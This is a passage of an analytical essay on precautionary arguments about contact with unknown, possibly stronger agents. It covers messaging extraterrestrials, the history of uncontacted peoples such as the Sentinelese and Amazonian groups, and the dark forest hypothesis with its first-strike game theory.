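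Zaitsev treated the silence of nearby civilizations as a sign of cowardice. He proposed adding a term to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy, for the small fraction brave enough to transmit. The others would need encouragement to do so. Brin reads the same silence as a possible warning. The silence doesn't show which of them is right, because we would also hear nothing if nobody were there.

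The possible benefits are very large. Baum and colleagues suggest that a kind civilization might help end hunger, poverty and disease, or use its first message to tell us how to avoid destroying ourselves with our technology. Scientific American's *We Should Message Extraterrestrial Civilizations, Not Just Listen for Them* adds that knowing others are out there might improve our behaviour, as belief in a watchful god does for many people.

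Optimists also argue that aggressive civilizations would tend to destroy themselves, so the old ones should be peaceful. Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET* objects that this argument generalizes from one planet, where resources are limited and cooperation is often beneficial. Brin points out that a species can be peaceful and still expand into other species' territory, as rabbits do.

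Baum and colleagues offer a more careful version. They note that we see no sign of a civilization that has filled the galaxy, perhaps because exponential growth can't last on that scale. The surviving civilizations would then be those that learned to live sustainably, and they would have little need of our resources. The exception is a civilization that expands as fast as it can sustain, which might well consume the Earth. IEET's *Scientific Fallibilism and SETI* argues that we have too few data to call extraterrestrials either benevolent or malevolent. That seems right if it means we can't be confident of either, but arguments like Baum and colleagues' can still make one somewhat more likely than the other.

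### The value of a message

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending as

U = p_d⟨M⟩ − C.

Here p_d is the probability that extraterrestrials detect us, ⟨M⟩ is the expected value of their response to humanity, and C is the financial cost. ⟨M⟩ is (1 − p)G − pL in the notation of the break-even formula, where p is the probability that whoever detects us is harmful. ⟨M⟩ is negative when p is above G/(G + L).

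A low chance of detection shrinks the expected gain or loss from sending a message, but doesn't change which of the two it is. Suppose a message has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching anyone, 1% of possible listeners are harmful and the rest are friendly, and a harmful one would kill all eight billion of us. The expected loss is 80 deaths. To outweigh it, a friendly listener would have to do as much good as saving about 81 million lives. That is a large number, but about as many people die every 16 months at the current rate.

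With the same one-in-a-million chance, a message that costs $1 million is worth sending only if the expected value of the response is more than $1 trillion. Haqq-Misra at first writes as though U were positive whenever ⟨M⟩ is, but later adds the correct condition that p_d⟨M⟩ must exceed C.

He thinks we can't find out whether ⟨M⟩ is positive or negative before we discover somebody, so a policy has to assume an answer:

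| Policy | Assumed value of ⟨M⟩ | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | Below zero | Don't send until SETI finds somebody |
| Assumed benevolence | Zero or above | Send if the expected benefit exceeds the cost |
| Preliminary neutrality | Zero | Let those who want to send pay for it, and stop once anyone is found |

Precautionary malevolence is the precautionary argument applied to METI. Despite its name, it doesn't require most extraterrestrials to be malevolent, because a small chance of a large loss can make ⟨M⟩ negative. Haqq-Misra also considers a stricter version, in which we wait until humans have become morally wiser. He expects that to take hundreds or thousands of years and asks why we should listen in the meantime. One answer is that finding out we are not alone would be a major discovery even if we never replied.

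Even METI supporters who assume that extraterrestrials are benevolent might have reason to wait before transmitting. Haqq-Misra expected METI to become cheaper as new telescopes found better targets.

Preliminary neutrality is the hardest to defend. Setting ⟨M⟩ at zero assumes that the expected benefits and harms of contact cancel exactly. If friendly and harmful listeners are equally likely, they cancel only when G equals L. Haqq-Misra later justifies the policy by saying that contact is improbable, which is a claim about p_d. He also says that success would be a "transformational jackpot", which is hard to reconcile with an expected value of zero.

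His evidence for neutrality is that nobody has answered the few messages that could have had a reply by now. This is weak evidence about motives, since it's possible that nobody received them. A reply to the 1999 call couldn't reach us before 2063, even from its nearest target. The rule about stopping also has a gap, because if we find somebody through a reply to our message, they will have known about us for years before we stop sending.

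### Does the halting problem settle it?

Haqq-Misra supports his claim about our ignorance with a mathematical proof. It uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can answer this correctly for every program and input. The proof about METI goes as follows:

1. Suppose a machine T can take any set of observations and work out whether contact would bring net benefit or net harm. If the observations aren't enough, it stays in its starting state.
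2. Build a second machine, T′, that halts if and only if T reaches an answer.
3. Whether T answers is now a question about whether T′ halts.
4. The halting problem is undecidable, so the METI question is undecidable too.

Step 4 doesn't follow. To show that a problem is undecidable, one must show that a method for solving it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra does the reverse and turns the METI question into a question about halting. Anyone can do the same with an easy question. Suppose one program checks whether 17 is prime, and a second program halts if and only if the first gives an answer. By the reasoning in steps 3 and 4, nobody could determine whether 17 is prime. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but for many particular programs it is easy to tell whether they halt.

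"Would contact benefit or harm humanity?" also can't be undecidable, because it is a single question with two possible answers. Undecidable problems have infinitely many cases, such as all possible programs. A question is decidable if a correct program exists, even if we don't know which program it is, and here either a program that prints "benefit" or one that prints "harm" is correct. Haqq-Misra could treat every possible set of observations as a separate case, but he would still need the missing reduction.

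If the proof worked, it would also contradict his own conclusion that the discovery of extraterrestrials could settle the question. T may use any information, including a signal from another star or a thousand years of friendly contact, so the proof would rule out learning from those too.

### What we could learn without contact

Without the proof, Haqq-Misra can still make the weaker claim, which he credits to the astronomer Alan Penny, that we cannot know how extraterrestrials would treat us until we find them. This claim is fairly plausible because we have never observed another civilization.

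But it is probably too strong. Baum and colleagues expect astronomers to narrow the possibilities by learning how common Earth-like planets and atmospheres are, and physicists can set limits on how fast a civilization could expand. Astronomers might also discover the remains of an extinct civilization through telescopes, without anyone sending a message. None of this would reveal a particular listener's motives with certainty, but deciding about METI only requires judging whether p is above or below the threshold, and weak evidence can help with that.

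Finding a living civilization might not settle the matter either. A friendly signal is weak evidence of friendly motives if a hostile sender would transmit the same signal. The same problem arises with the promises of a god who might be lying.

Haqq-Misra concludes that we can't justify a moratorium as a way of learning before acting, because it would last until SETI succeeded. He follows Korbitz (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, in doubting that the principle can do much to support one. His argument is a good one against waiting for research to show that METI is safe. It doesn't affect Billingham and Benford's moratorium, which would end when people agreed on what to do, because people could agree to accept a risk without knowing exactly how large it was. It also doesn't show that we should send messages. If ⟨M⟩ is negative on the evidence we have, refusing is the better choice even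 if we never learn more.

As in many other cases, a strong precautionary principle counts against both sending messages and staying silent, because silence might deprive us of advice that would have prevented a catastrophe of our own making. Critics of METI who rely on the principle therefore have to argue that harm from a listener is the more credible danger.

### The range of possible encounters

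Baum and colleagues looked at how contact might go without estimating how likely each outcome is. Their overview contains 27 scenarios:

| Result for humanity | Number of scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 5 | They share science, or help us avoid a catastrophe |
| Neutral | 7 | They stay hidden, or have nothing useful to tell us |
| Intentionally harmful | 6 | They enslave us, or attack us as a threat |
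| Unintentionally harmful | 9 | They bring a disease, or lose control of their own machines |

They warn that a longer list of harms doesn't make harm more likely. The principle of indifference gives each possibility equal probability, so its result depends on how the possibilities are sorted. If we gave all 27 scenarios equal probability, the chance of harm would be 15/27, or about 56%. If we gave equal probability to benefit, neutrality and harm, it would be about 33%.

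Extraterrestrials could harm us without meaning to. They might crush us by accident while doing something unrelated, much as people destroy the habitat of a species they never noticed. They might release self-replicating probes that spread out of control, or an artificial intelligence with goals its makers didn't intend. Even friendly visitors could carry a disease, although their germs may be too unlike ours to infect us. Friendly contact could also demoralise us so badly that our societies collapsed, as has happened to some peoples on Earth.

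An ethical civilization might harm us deliberately too. Baum and colleagues imagine one that values all lives equally and concludes that our resources could support more lives without us. Another might see how quickly we are expanding and strike early to protect everyone else.

These possibilities weaken the symmetry objection. Most of the large benefits depend on someone choosing to help us, whereas malice, indifference, accidents and even some forms of altruism could all lead to disaster. But advocates of METI can reply that many of these disasters do not depend on our messages. Runaway probes that sweep through the galaxy, for example, would reach Earth anyway. Only the harms that a message makes more likely are relevant to deciding whether to send one, which excludes several of the indifferent agents. Visitors who bring a disease are still relevant if they came because of our message.

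Baum and colleagues also recommend caution about what we say. Earlier messages described the structure of DNA, which a hostile listener could use to design a biological weapon. Baum and colleagues would begin with simple mathematics instead. This has almost no drawbacks, so even someone who thinks the danger is remote could accept it.

### Is Earth already visible?

Advocates of METI often reply that it is too late to hide. Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for more than a billion years, our radio broadcasts have been leaking into space for about a century, and our cities shine at night. Critics call this the barn door argument, after the proverb about shutting the barn door once the horse has bolted. *A(nother) Cosmic Wager* (2019) compares the argument with Pascal's wager.

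The facts only partly support the claim that extraterrestrials could already know about us. Advanced astronomers could tell from a great distance that Earth has life, but an oxygen atmosphere doesn't show that anyone here has a radio. Brin cites a calculation by Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute who has defended sending messages, that even the television and radar signals of the 1980s wouldn't be detectable very far away unless somebody aimed an enormous antenna at us. A deliberate message is easier to detect because it is concentrated in a narrow beam and aimed at a chosen star.

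We can put the argument into Haqq-Misra's formula by separating the probability of detection with the message, p₁, from the probability without it, p₀. The value of sending is then

(p₁ − p₀)⟨M⟩ − C.

If everyone who matters has already detected us, p₁ equals p₀ and the message adds neither danger nor benefit, so the sender has wasted C by transmitting it. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat and a critic of METI, makes the same point when he says that its advocates "want their efforts to have consequences". They therefore can't also defend METI on the grounds that it will have none.

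Advocates reply that some extraterrestrials may already know about us and be waiting for a deliberate message before they respond. A message to them could start a conversation without revealing our existence. A hostile civilization would have less reason to wait for an invitation, so a message to listeners who already know about us is more likely to bring a friendly response than a harmful one. But the same message also reaches any listeners who hadn't noticed us, and we can't tell which kind is out there.

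Some advocates also argue that anyone who wanted to harm us would have done so already, but there hasn't been enough time. The first radio broadcasts have travelled only about 100 light years, and a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take 500 years to cover 50 light years. A ship sent to attack us decades ago could still be centuries away.

Past messages were weak, and if Billingham and Benford are right that listeners are very unlikely to detect them, the messages have done little harm and would probably have done little good. The dispute is therefore mainly about the much stronger transmitters that people could build next.

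### Radar and city lights

The overreach objection is that a ban on attracting attention would also cover activities other than METI. Astronomers bounce powerful radar beams off asteroids, armed forces use radar to watch for missiles, and cities light their streets. All of these could attract attention, whether or not we intend it. Haqq-Misra observes that an extreme moratorium would cover visible light and even the gases in our atmosphere, and cites Shostak's view that hiding our radio leakage would be far too burdensome.

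The break-even calculation lets us treat these cases differently because radar and street lights have uses that don't depend on contact, so stopping them has a large D. An asteroid radar with the same expected loss as the message in the earlier example, 80 deaths, would still be worth running if we expected it to save more than 80 lives. A message's only use apart from contact is what it teaches people on Earth, and a sender who wants only that can aim at a lifeless planet, as the Soviet scientists did.

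Radar is also less likely to reach anyone, because its beams sweep past other stars briefly and by chance, whereas senders of messages pick stars that might have inhabited planets. But this is a difference of degree, and a critic of METI shouldn't exempt radar altogether. Billingham and Benford, who expected transmitters to become ten to a hundred times more powerful within a couple of decades, want the international debate to cover leakage as well as messages.

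In another version of the objection, Shostak argues that if the worst outcome is everyone's death and the risk never falls to zero, no level of risk is acceptable and a moratorium would last forever. Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) asks whether we want to be a civilization "forever shackled by fear". The objection is a serious problem for anyone who relies on maximin or demands proof of safety, but not for Brin, who would accept a small enough risk, or for anyone who compares p with a threshold above zero.

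### Rules for replies, none for greetings

Under a long-standing rule among astronomers, set out in a declaration that the International Academy of Astronautics sent to the United Nations in 2000, nobody should reply to an extraterrestrial signal until appropriate international consultations have taken place. Billingham and Benford find it odd that the rule doesn't also require consultation before we send messages to civilizations we know nothing about, since we would at least have studied the signal of one we were answering.

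Michaud's draft of a second protocol would have closed this gap by calling for consultation before any deliberate transmission. An academy study group deleted the passage at a meeting in Valencia in 2006, Centauri Dreams (2007) reported. Brin, Michaud and Billingham resigned from SETI committees to protest their colleagues' handling of METI. In 2015, after scientists discussed METI at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Elon Musk and 27 others signed a statement warning of its dangers.

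*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), a draft replacement for the academy's 2010 declaration, says that nobody should reply to a confirmed signal before consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. The draft still doesn't cover messages sent before anyone has detected a signal, as a footnote states. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), no policy guides or limits METI.

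*Strategic Communication Protocols for Interstellar Objects Using a Threat-Communication Viability Index* (2025) recommends that if a possible alien craft passes through our solar system, we speak first only if our existence is threatened, because an unprompted message might make us look weak or naive. ISSI's *Introduction & Bibliography*, from a project on humanity's "cosmic footprint", treats messages, radio leakage and the contamination of other worlds together as matters that need governing.

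The philosopher Chelsea Haramia focuses on what senders owe to other people. DeMarines and Haramia (2020), in *The Morality of Interstellar Messaging*, argue that future generations would bear much of the risk and can't speak for themselves, so an accountable global body should make and enforce rules. This argument doesn't require estimating the extraterrestrials' motives, because it would apply even if they were probably friendly. *The Search for Technosignatures* refers readers to Haramia's book *Ethics and Extraterrestrial Communication* (2026) for a fuller discussion of the moral responsibilities of those who send messages.

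Such a body would have to act fairly soon. Brin expects that within a decade or two, private owners will have transmitters that can reach across many light years, and one person acting alone could then send a message.

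## Isolated peoples who refuse contact with outsiders

Small societies have often met far stronger outsiders whose aims they couldn't know, so the precautionary argument has actual cases to draw on. Some peoples still avoid such meetings. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Survival, which campaigns for indigenous rights, uses "uncontacted" for people who have no lasting relationship with outsiders. These peoples know that outsiders exist and choose to keep away.

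### The Sentinelese

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel, an island of about 60 square kilometres in India's Andaman archipelago. Most estimates of their population fall between 50 and 200, and no outsider understands their language.

In 1880 the British officer Maurice Portman landed with an armed party to make contact and took six islanders captive. The two adults died of illness soon after reaching Port Blair, the main town of the Andamans. When the four children also began to fall ill, Portman quickly sent them back to the island with presents, and they may have carried the infection home. He later admitted that the British had only increased the islanders' "general terror of, and hostility to, all comers".

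The Sentinelese refuse most contact with outsiders, but they make arrowheads from the iron of wrecked ships, and in 1991 they met Indian anthropologists peacefully. India stopped its visits in 1997. It bans everyone from approaching the island and patrols the surrounding sea. For the 2027 census, officials have considered counting the islanders from a distance by their body heat, according to PTI's *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'* (2025).

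The Sentinelese are hostile to most people who come close. After the 2004 tsunami, a Sentinelese man fired arrows at a helicopter sent to check on the islanders. In 2006, islanders killed two fishermen who had drifted ashore, according to The Boston Globe's *YouTuber is arrested after leaving Diet Coke on isolated tribe's island*. In 2018, they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had landed illegally to convert them.

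The YouTuber was Mykhailo Polyakov, an American who reached the island in March 2025. He blew a whistle for an hour to attract attention, spent about five minutes on the beach, and left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut. In IBTimes UK's *Who Is Mykhailo Viktorovych Polyakov?*, he says he was vaccinated against flu and measles and wanted to "propel" the islanders "thousands of years into the future". He served a jail term, paid a 15,000-rupee fine and left India in April 2026, according to The Wave Andaman's *US YouTuber leaves Andaman after serving sentence*. A month later he published a video of the trip.

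From the beach, the Sentinelese can't tell a rescuer from a kidnapper, and they usually treat both as dangerous. The precautionary argument recommends this, but it can get harmless people killed, as happened to two fishermen in 2006. If the islanders remember the British kidnappings of 1880 or similar raids, however, they aren't acting from pure ignorance of outsiders' motives.

Their neighbours' history suggests that the Sentinelese were right to refuse contact. Survival International reports that the Great Andamanese numbered almost 7,000 when the British colonised the islands in the 1850s and number about 50 today. The Onge lost 85% of their people, and all the Jangil died. However, North Sentinel is small and remote, and the British mostly ignored it. Portman once suggested that if the government turned the island into a coconut plantation, it should capture the inhabitants and keep them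 in a camp for several days, until they got used to the British. If the government had gone ahead, bows and arrows would hardly have stopped it. Premise 4 of the argument, that refusal is an option, holds for the Sentinelese largely because the stronger side has let them refuse.

### What contact did in South America

The best figures come from *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014), which used censuses of 238 surviving indigenous societies in Brazil. The study dated contact from the first sustained peaceful dealings with outsiders. In the 24 societies with good enough counts from the following 20 years, the population fell by 43% on average. Among societies whose records show a crash linked to contact, three in four lost more than 80% of their people.

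Much of the damage came before peaceful contact. For 22 societies, there were population estimates from an average of 45 years before peaceful contact. By the time of that contact, these populations had fallen by about 82%. Outsiders can raid a group that has never had peaceful contact with them, and the group can catch their diseases from neighbouring peoples.

Most of the surviving societies were growing again within ten years, typically by about 4% a year. At that rate, a society makes up a 43% loss in 14 years and an 80% loss in 41 years. But Stephen Corry, then Survival's director, objects in Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don't Need the "Protection" of Western Anthropologists* that peoples who don't survive contact never recover. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that colonisation wiped out about three quarters of Brazil's known societies, and their sample can't include those.

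*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The average epidemic killed 25% of a society in a year, and the worst killed 97%. Death rates have fallen over time, from 24% in 1963 to a predicted 10% for a contact in 2015, according to the paper's statistical model. The four recorded epidemics after 2000 each killed under 5%, though two were hepatitis, which is rarely fatal.

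The researchers found these cases by searching for words such as "epidemics" and "disease", so the 25% is the average toll of a recorded epidemic. Including contacts that made nobody ill would lower the average toll of contact. But the researchers also left out several missionary contacts that killed many people, because the records were too poor.

### Violence, disease and loss of land

Survival International claims that disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. That goes beyond the evidence from Hamilton and colleagues, who measured the fall in population from all causes together. Survival's own examples have mixed causes:

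| People | Reported loss | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Suruí Paiter, Brazil, 1980–86 | 75% | Measles and tuberculosis |
| Nambikwara, Brazil, after contact | Over 90% | Mostly flu, malaria, measles and tuberculosis |
| Nukak, Colombia, from the late 1980s | Over 50% | Disease and violence |
| Great Andamanese, from the 1850s | Over 99% | Disease and violence |

Some of the violence was deliberate. Survival's founders were responding to reports from Brazil in the 1960s that attackers had shot and poisoned indigenous people and bombed their villages. In Indonesia, armed militias still enter the Hongana Manyawa's forest to kill or kidnap them.

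People can also die because outsiders take or spoil their land. Survival finds that logging threatens 64% of uncontacted groups and mining 41%. Invaders frighten away game and poison rivers, so a group may go hungry before it meets any of them. Many loggers are probably indifferent to the people who live in the forest and simply want the timber. Survival considers industries like theirs the greatest threat to uncontacted peoples.

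These causes make one another worse. Alex Tinyú, a Nukak man who was a child when settlers and armed groups invaded, told Survival that flu killed whole families and left children with no one to feed them. Some starved, and some adults poisoned themselves out of grief. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a similar dispute among anthropologists about the whole continent. Most blame diseases that people had no resistance to, while others give as much weight to wars, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates.

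The gains from contact could be tiny compared with the losses. A Matis woman in Brazil whose family died after contact in the 1970s said that "all we got in return were a few machetes" (Mongabay, *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples*, 2025).

### Kind visitors can kill too

In 1981 Sydney Possuelo led an expedition for FUNAI, Brazil's agency for indigenous affairs, to contact the Arara. He was determined that nobody would die and brought doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter, but many of the Arara caught diseases and died.

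Walker and colleagues describe two Aché bands in Paraguay, 60 people in all, whose visitors gave them food and constant medical care after contact in 1978 and 1979. Only one person died as a result of contact. But in Peru, missionaries looked after the Yora for up to six months and then went on leave. Dozens of people died within weeks, though the missionaries' motives had presumably not changed.

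The precautionary argument usually treats harm as a matter of motives, which understates the danger here. Let h be the probability that visitors have harmful motives and cause a disaster, and d the probability that well-meaning visitors cause one by accident. The total probability of disaster is

p = h + (1 − h)d.

Suppose visitors have a 10% chance of harming an isolated people deliberately and, independently, a 40% chance of harming them by accident. The total chance of harm is then 46%, and proof that the visitors are kind would reduce it only to 40%. An isolated people could therefore be right to refuse visitors whose motives they fully trust.

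### Should governments make contact first?

Until the 1980s, Brazil sent expeditions to contact isolated peoples, partly to open their land for development. In 1987 FUNAI, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, adopted a policy of protecting the land and leaving the people alone. In *No Contact*, Malik (2011) asks whether shielding people from modernity is good for them, and who should decide.

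In *Protecting isolated tribes*, Walker and Hill (2015) argued for "controlled contact" instead. They thought that isolated groups were too small and too vulnerable to disease to last, and that governments couldn't keep miners and loggers out. Since contact would come anyway, they preferred to send doctors and interpreters who would stay for more than a year. This is the second form of the symmetry objection, that leaving people alone may be as deadly as meeting them.

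Their argument depends on three quantities. Let m be the share of a group that planned contact kills, u the share that unplanned contact kills, and a the probability of unplanned contact if the government stays away. Planned contact costs fewer lives when m is less than a × u, which means

a > m/u.

| Planned contact kills (m) | Unplanned contact kills (u) | Planned contact is better if a is above |
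|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in the two Aché bands | 43% | 4% |
| 10%, as in the forecast for 2015 | 43% | 23% |
| 43%, if planning makes no difference | 43% | Never |
| 10% | 15%, if doctors are on standby | 67% |

The inputs are rough, since the 43% is an average over several kinds of contact, the 10% is the predicted toll of an epidemic, and the 15% is only an illustration. Still, they show that both sides could be right about different groups. Survival warns that almost half of all uncontacted groups could disappear within ten years if the present invasions continue. For those groups a is high, which strengthens Walker and Hill's case unless somebody stops the invasions.

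Critics reply that governments can prevent many of these contacts. In *Scientists Must Let World's Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions* (The Guardian, 2015), David Hill examined the five most recent lasting contacts with distinct groups in Peru. Only one may have begun by accident. Loggers, missionaries or energy companies had sought the others, and Peru's government had sold drilling and logging rights on isolated peoples' land. Hill also doubted that a government that fails to care for people already in contact would keep doctors in the forest for years. This seems the strongest practical objection, since keeping the death toll low among the Aché required that sort of commitment.

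He also disputes the success stories. Walker and Hill cited the Yora as a case of peaceful contact, but almost half of the Yora died within six months of that contact.

The claim that isolated groups can't last is hard to test. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, groups of more than 500 people almost never died out in the century after contact, while groups of two nearly always did. But the simulations left out inbreeding, one of the dangers Walker and Hill emphasised, and real groups have recovered from fewer than ten people. Corry finds no evidence that many groups have died out without outside interference, though probably nobody would have recorded it if one had.

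The calculation also leaves out what isolated people want. According to Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, Kim Hill, the co-author of the proposal, reports that people who come out of isolation often say they had feared slavery or death. Walker and Hill infer that few would choose isolation if they knew the facts. But nobody can explain the facts to them without making contact, as Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* points out. The facts may not be reassuring either, since contact could mean joining the world's poor, as the anthropologist John Bodley noted in a letter to *Science*.

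Ten indigenous organisations rejected the proposal as "dangerous and illegal" in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. One of them represents the Aché, whose survival is the best evidence that planned contact can be safe.

A people that stays hidden can make contact later but can't undo it, which favours waiting when a is low or uncertain. *Isolated tribes* (Feather, 2015) suggests guarding the land, improving health in nearby villages and preparing emergency medical help in case a group makes contact itself. Such help would lower u, which raises the threshold for planned contact, and it would save lives even if Walker and Hill are right that contact is coming.

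### How far does the record apply to other agents?

People often cite this history as a warning about other powerful strangers, including any extraterrestrials who might receive our messages. But much of the death toll depended on shared biology. Measles spread from settlers to the Suruí because both were human. A simulator couldn't infect us, and an extraterrestrial might not be able to. We can therefore learn little about such agents from the share of deaths due to disease, except that a meeting can be deadly in ways neither side intends.

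Competition for land is more relevant. The loggers' indifference was dangerous because other people lived among the trees they wanted. Any stronger agent could endanger us in the same way if it needed something we depend on, but not if it had no use for anything we have.

In another respect, the record may be too encouraging. India protects the Sentinelese, and Brazil stopped seeking contact with isolated peoples, partly because officials came to see them as human beings with rights. An agent less like us might never develop that concern for us.

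The samples also make it hard to estimate a base rate. The epidemic records overrepresent harmful contacts, while the census records leave out the peoples who died out. Peoples who still hide today may be those whose ancestors had the worst experiences, so their fear isn't reliable evidence of what happened to everyone. Nearly all the outsiders in these studies were part of European colonial expansion or the states that grew out of it, so the 59 societies in the epidemic study are not independent tests of how stronger agents behave.

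## The dark forest: striking first because motives are unknown

Isolated peoples protect themselves mainly by keeping away from stronger outsiders. In *The Dark Forest* (2008), the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin imagines civilizations that go further and destroy any others they find, because they can't know what those others want. The novel compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, each trying not to make a sound. A hunter who comes across anyone else, even a child, shoots them.

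Scientists discuss the dark forest hypothesis as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations in a galaxy that seems to have had room and time for many. The hypothesis is that other civilizations are hiding because somebody destroys any that reveal themselves.

### The reasoning in the novel

An astrophysicist in the novel, Ye Wenjie, gives another character two axioms:

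1. Survival is the primary need of every civilization.
2. Civilizations keep expanding, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

She adds two ideas. The "chain of suspicion" arises because two peaceful civilizations can't be sure of each other's motives. Even if one became convinced that the other was peaceful, it couldn't be sure that the other trusted it in return, and a peaceful civilization that feels threatened may attack. Rivals on Earth can reduce this doubt by talking, but a single exchange between stars can take centuries. The "technological explosion" is the possibility that a backward civilization will suddenly advance, perhaps in less time than a fleet needs to reach it, so even a civilization that is harmless today isn't safe to ignore.

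The case for striking first is a version of the precautionary argument in which the precaution is to kill rather than to refuse, as in the case of the man with the button. The attacker is stronger now but fears becoming the weaker side, so the power gap may be only temporary.

The dark forest axioms alone don't justify striking first. They imply that the other civilization might destroy us, but a strike could also lead to our destruction if the target survives or another civilization sees the strike. Since the worst outcome is the same either way, even maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, gives no reason to attack. An argument for striking has to compare how likely our destruction is if we strike and if we don't.

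The second axiom is also a doubtful reason for war. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, points out that a civilization able to travel between stars must know how to recycle almost everything aboard its ships. Using the same methods at home would take less effort than raiding inhabited planets. A defender of Liu can reply that steady growth exhausts any fixed supply, because consumption growing 1% a year rises about 21,000-fold in 1,000 years. But perhaps no civilization grows like that for long, as Baum and colleagues suggested.

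### Hiding or attacking

Liu's hunters both hide and shoot, but a shot may reveal the hunter. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) compares sixteen treatments of whether one agent should strike another first. In one of them, from 2015, Chao Yu accepts most of the novel's reasoning but recommends only concealment. Yu argues that a civilization that discovers another should leave it alone, because a more advanced civilization might notice the attack and come looking for the attacker.

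Navarro and Pereau model both policies in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*. In their game about survival, hiding is the best choice whatever the others do, because discovery means destruction. In another game, many civilizations learn of an exposed planet. Each wants it destroyed but would prefer that someone else do it, a situation economists call a volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose the planet's removal is worth v to each civilization and the attacker loses c by attacking. Attacking yields v − c. If Q is the probability that none of the others attacks, waiting yields v(1 − Q). A civilization is indifferent between the two when Q = c/v. With many civilizations, including this one barely changes the probability, so the chance that nobody attacks is also about c/v. If c is a tenth of v, somebody attacks about 90% of the time, even though any particular civilization almost never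 does.

Exposure can therefore be very dangerous even if each civilisation is unlikely to attack. But the game assumes that everyone benefits from the planet's destruction and that nobody can identify the attacker. If either assumption is wrong, the case for attacking is weaker, though fear of a single hostile neighbour may still be a reason to hide.

### When does a first strike pay?

Let h be the probability that the other civilization will destroy us if we leave it alone, s the probability that our strike succeeds, and L our loss if we are destroyed. The strike costs C, and there is a probability e that it exposes us to a third party who destroys us. Striking pays if

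h × s × L > C + e × L.

Two sets of made-up numbers give opposite answers:

| | Few neighbours | Many neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the other will destroy us (h) | 10% | 1% |
| Chance our strike succeeds (s) | 90% | 50% |
| Cost of the strike (C) | 0.1% of L | 0.1% of L |
| Chance a third party destroys us (e) | 1% | 2% |
| Expected loss avoided | 9% of L | 0.5% of L |
| Expected cost | 1.1% of L | 2.1% of L |
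| Better choice | Strike | Don't strike |

The break-even value of h is (C/L + e)/s, or about 1.2% in the first case and 4.2% in the second. Liu's argument is strongest where civilizations are so far apart that nobody is watching. But the hypothesis also requires civilizations to be common, since the silence would need no explanation if they were rare.

Hiding lowers h, and so weakens the reason to strike, because the other civilization has to find us before it can destroy us. Suppose the 10% in the first case assumes that it is certain to find us. If good concealment cuts the chance of discovery to one in ten, h falls to 1%, and the strike avoids an expected loss of 0.9% of L, which is too little to justify it.

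The calculation also gives no weight to the victims. Killing the man with the button took one life and might have saved eight billion. Here the attacker destroys one civilization to protect its own. If the two are the same size and the attacker values their lives equally, it should never strike on these terms, because a successful strike causes a loss of L to avoid an expected loss of only h × L. Even if the attacker counts its victims' lives only when they are harmless, h must be above 50% to justify a strike.

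Some formal versions of the argument reach Liu's conclusion by leaving out what the attacker could lose. The economist Wim Naudé presents two games in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), both based on earlier work by Shehab Yasser. In each, a civilization that destroys the other gains something and loses nothing, so striking is bound to be the best choice. In the second game, Earth also gains from striking, so the aliens face a hostile neighbour and their ignorance of its motives doesn't affect the result.

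### Witnesses nobody has seen

The risk of exposure, e, is the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on civilizations that the attacker hasn't detected. Ten of the sixteen treatments in Dam's survey assume that no such civilizations exist. Dam calculates how much an undetected civilization could matter.

In one example, a civilization faces three time steps and knows that its neighbour will attack it in the second and third. It has a 90% chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks. If nobody else exists, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, an advantage of about 0.72. Unseen parties could turn this into a disadvantage of up to 0.9 by attacking a civilization that strikes and helping one that doesn't. Striking is therefore sure to be the better choice only while the probability that an unseen party acts is at most

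0.722/(0.722 + 0.9) = 44.5%.

The limit drops to 3.9% with 200 later steps instead of two. Dam proves that the limit is below 50% for every course of action when an unseen party could be close enough to respond immediately.

This refutes the claim that a neighbour's hostility settles the question. It does not support restraint either, because the limit assumes the least favourable belief about unseen parties and applies equally to doing nothing. A strike might even protect the civilization that launches it. In another of Dam's examples, a strike attracts a weak attacker, and a much stronger one then goes elsewhere because the civilization may already be dead. The strike raises the civilization's expected survival from 1.97 to 4.87 of seven steps.

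### Retaliation

Korhonen studies the possibility that the target hits back. In the early Cold War, some American planners reasoned much as Liu's hunters do. In 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States bring about a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten it. The group reasoned that war would come sooner or later, and that a later one would be worse. The proposal failed for moral and political reasons, and because some Soviet warheads would probably have got through.

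Korhonen argues that a civilization we could never harm gains no security by destroying us, and that one we could harm has to fear retaliation. A single interstellar probe could be a terrible weapon, because one tonne moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of the world's nuclear arsenal.

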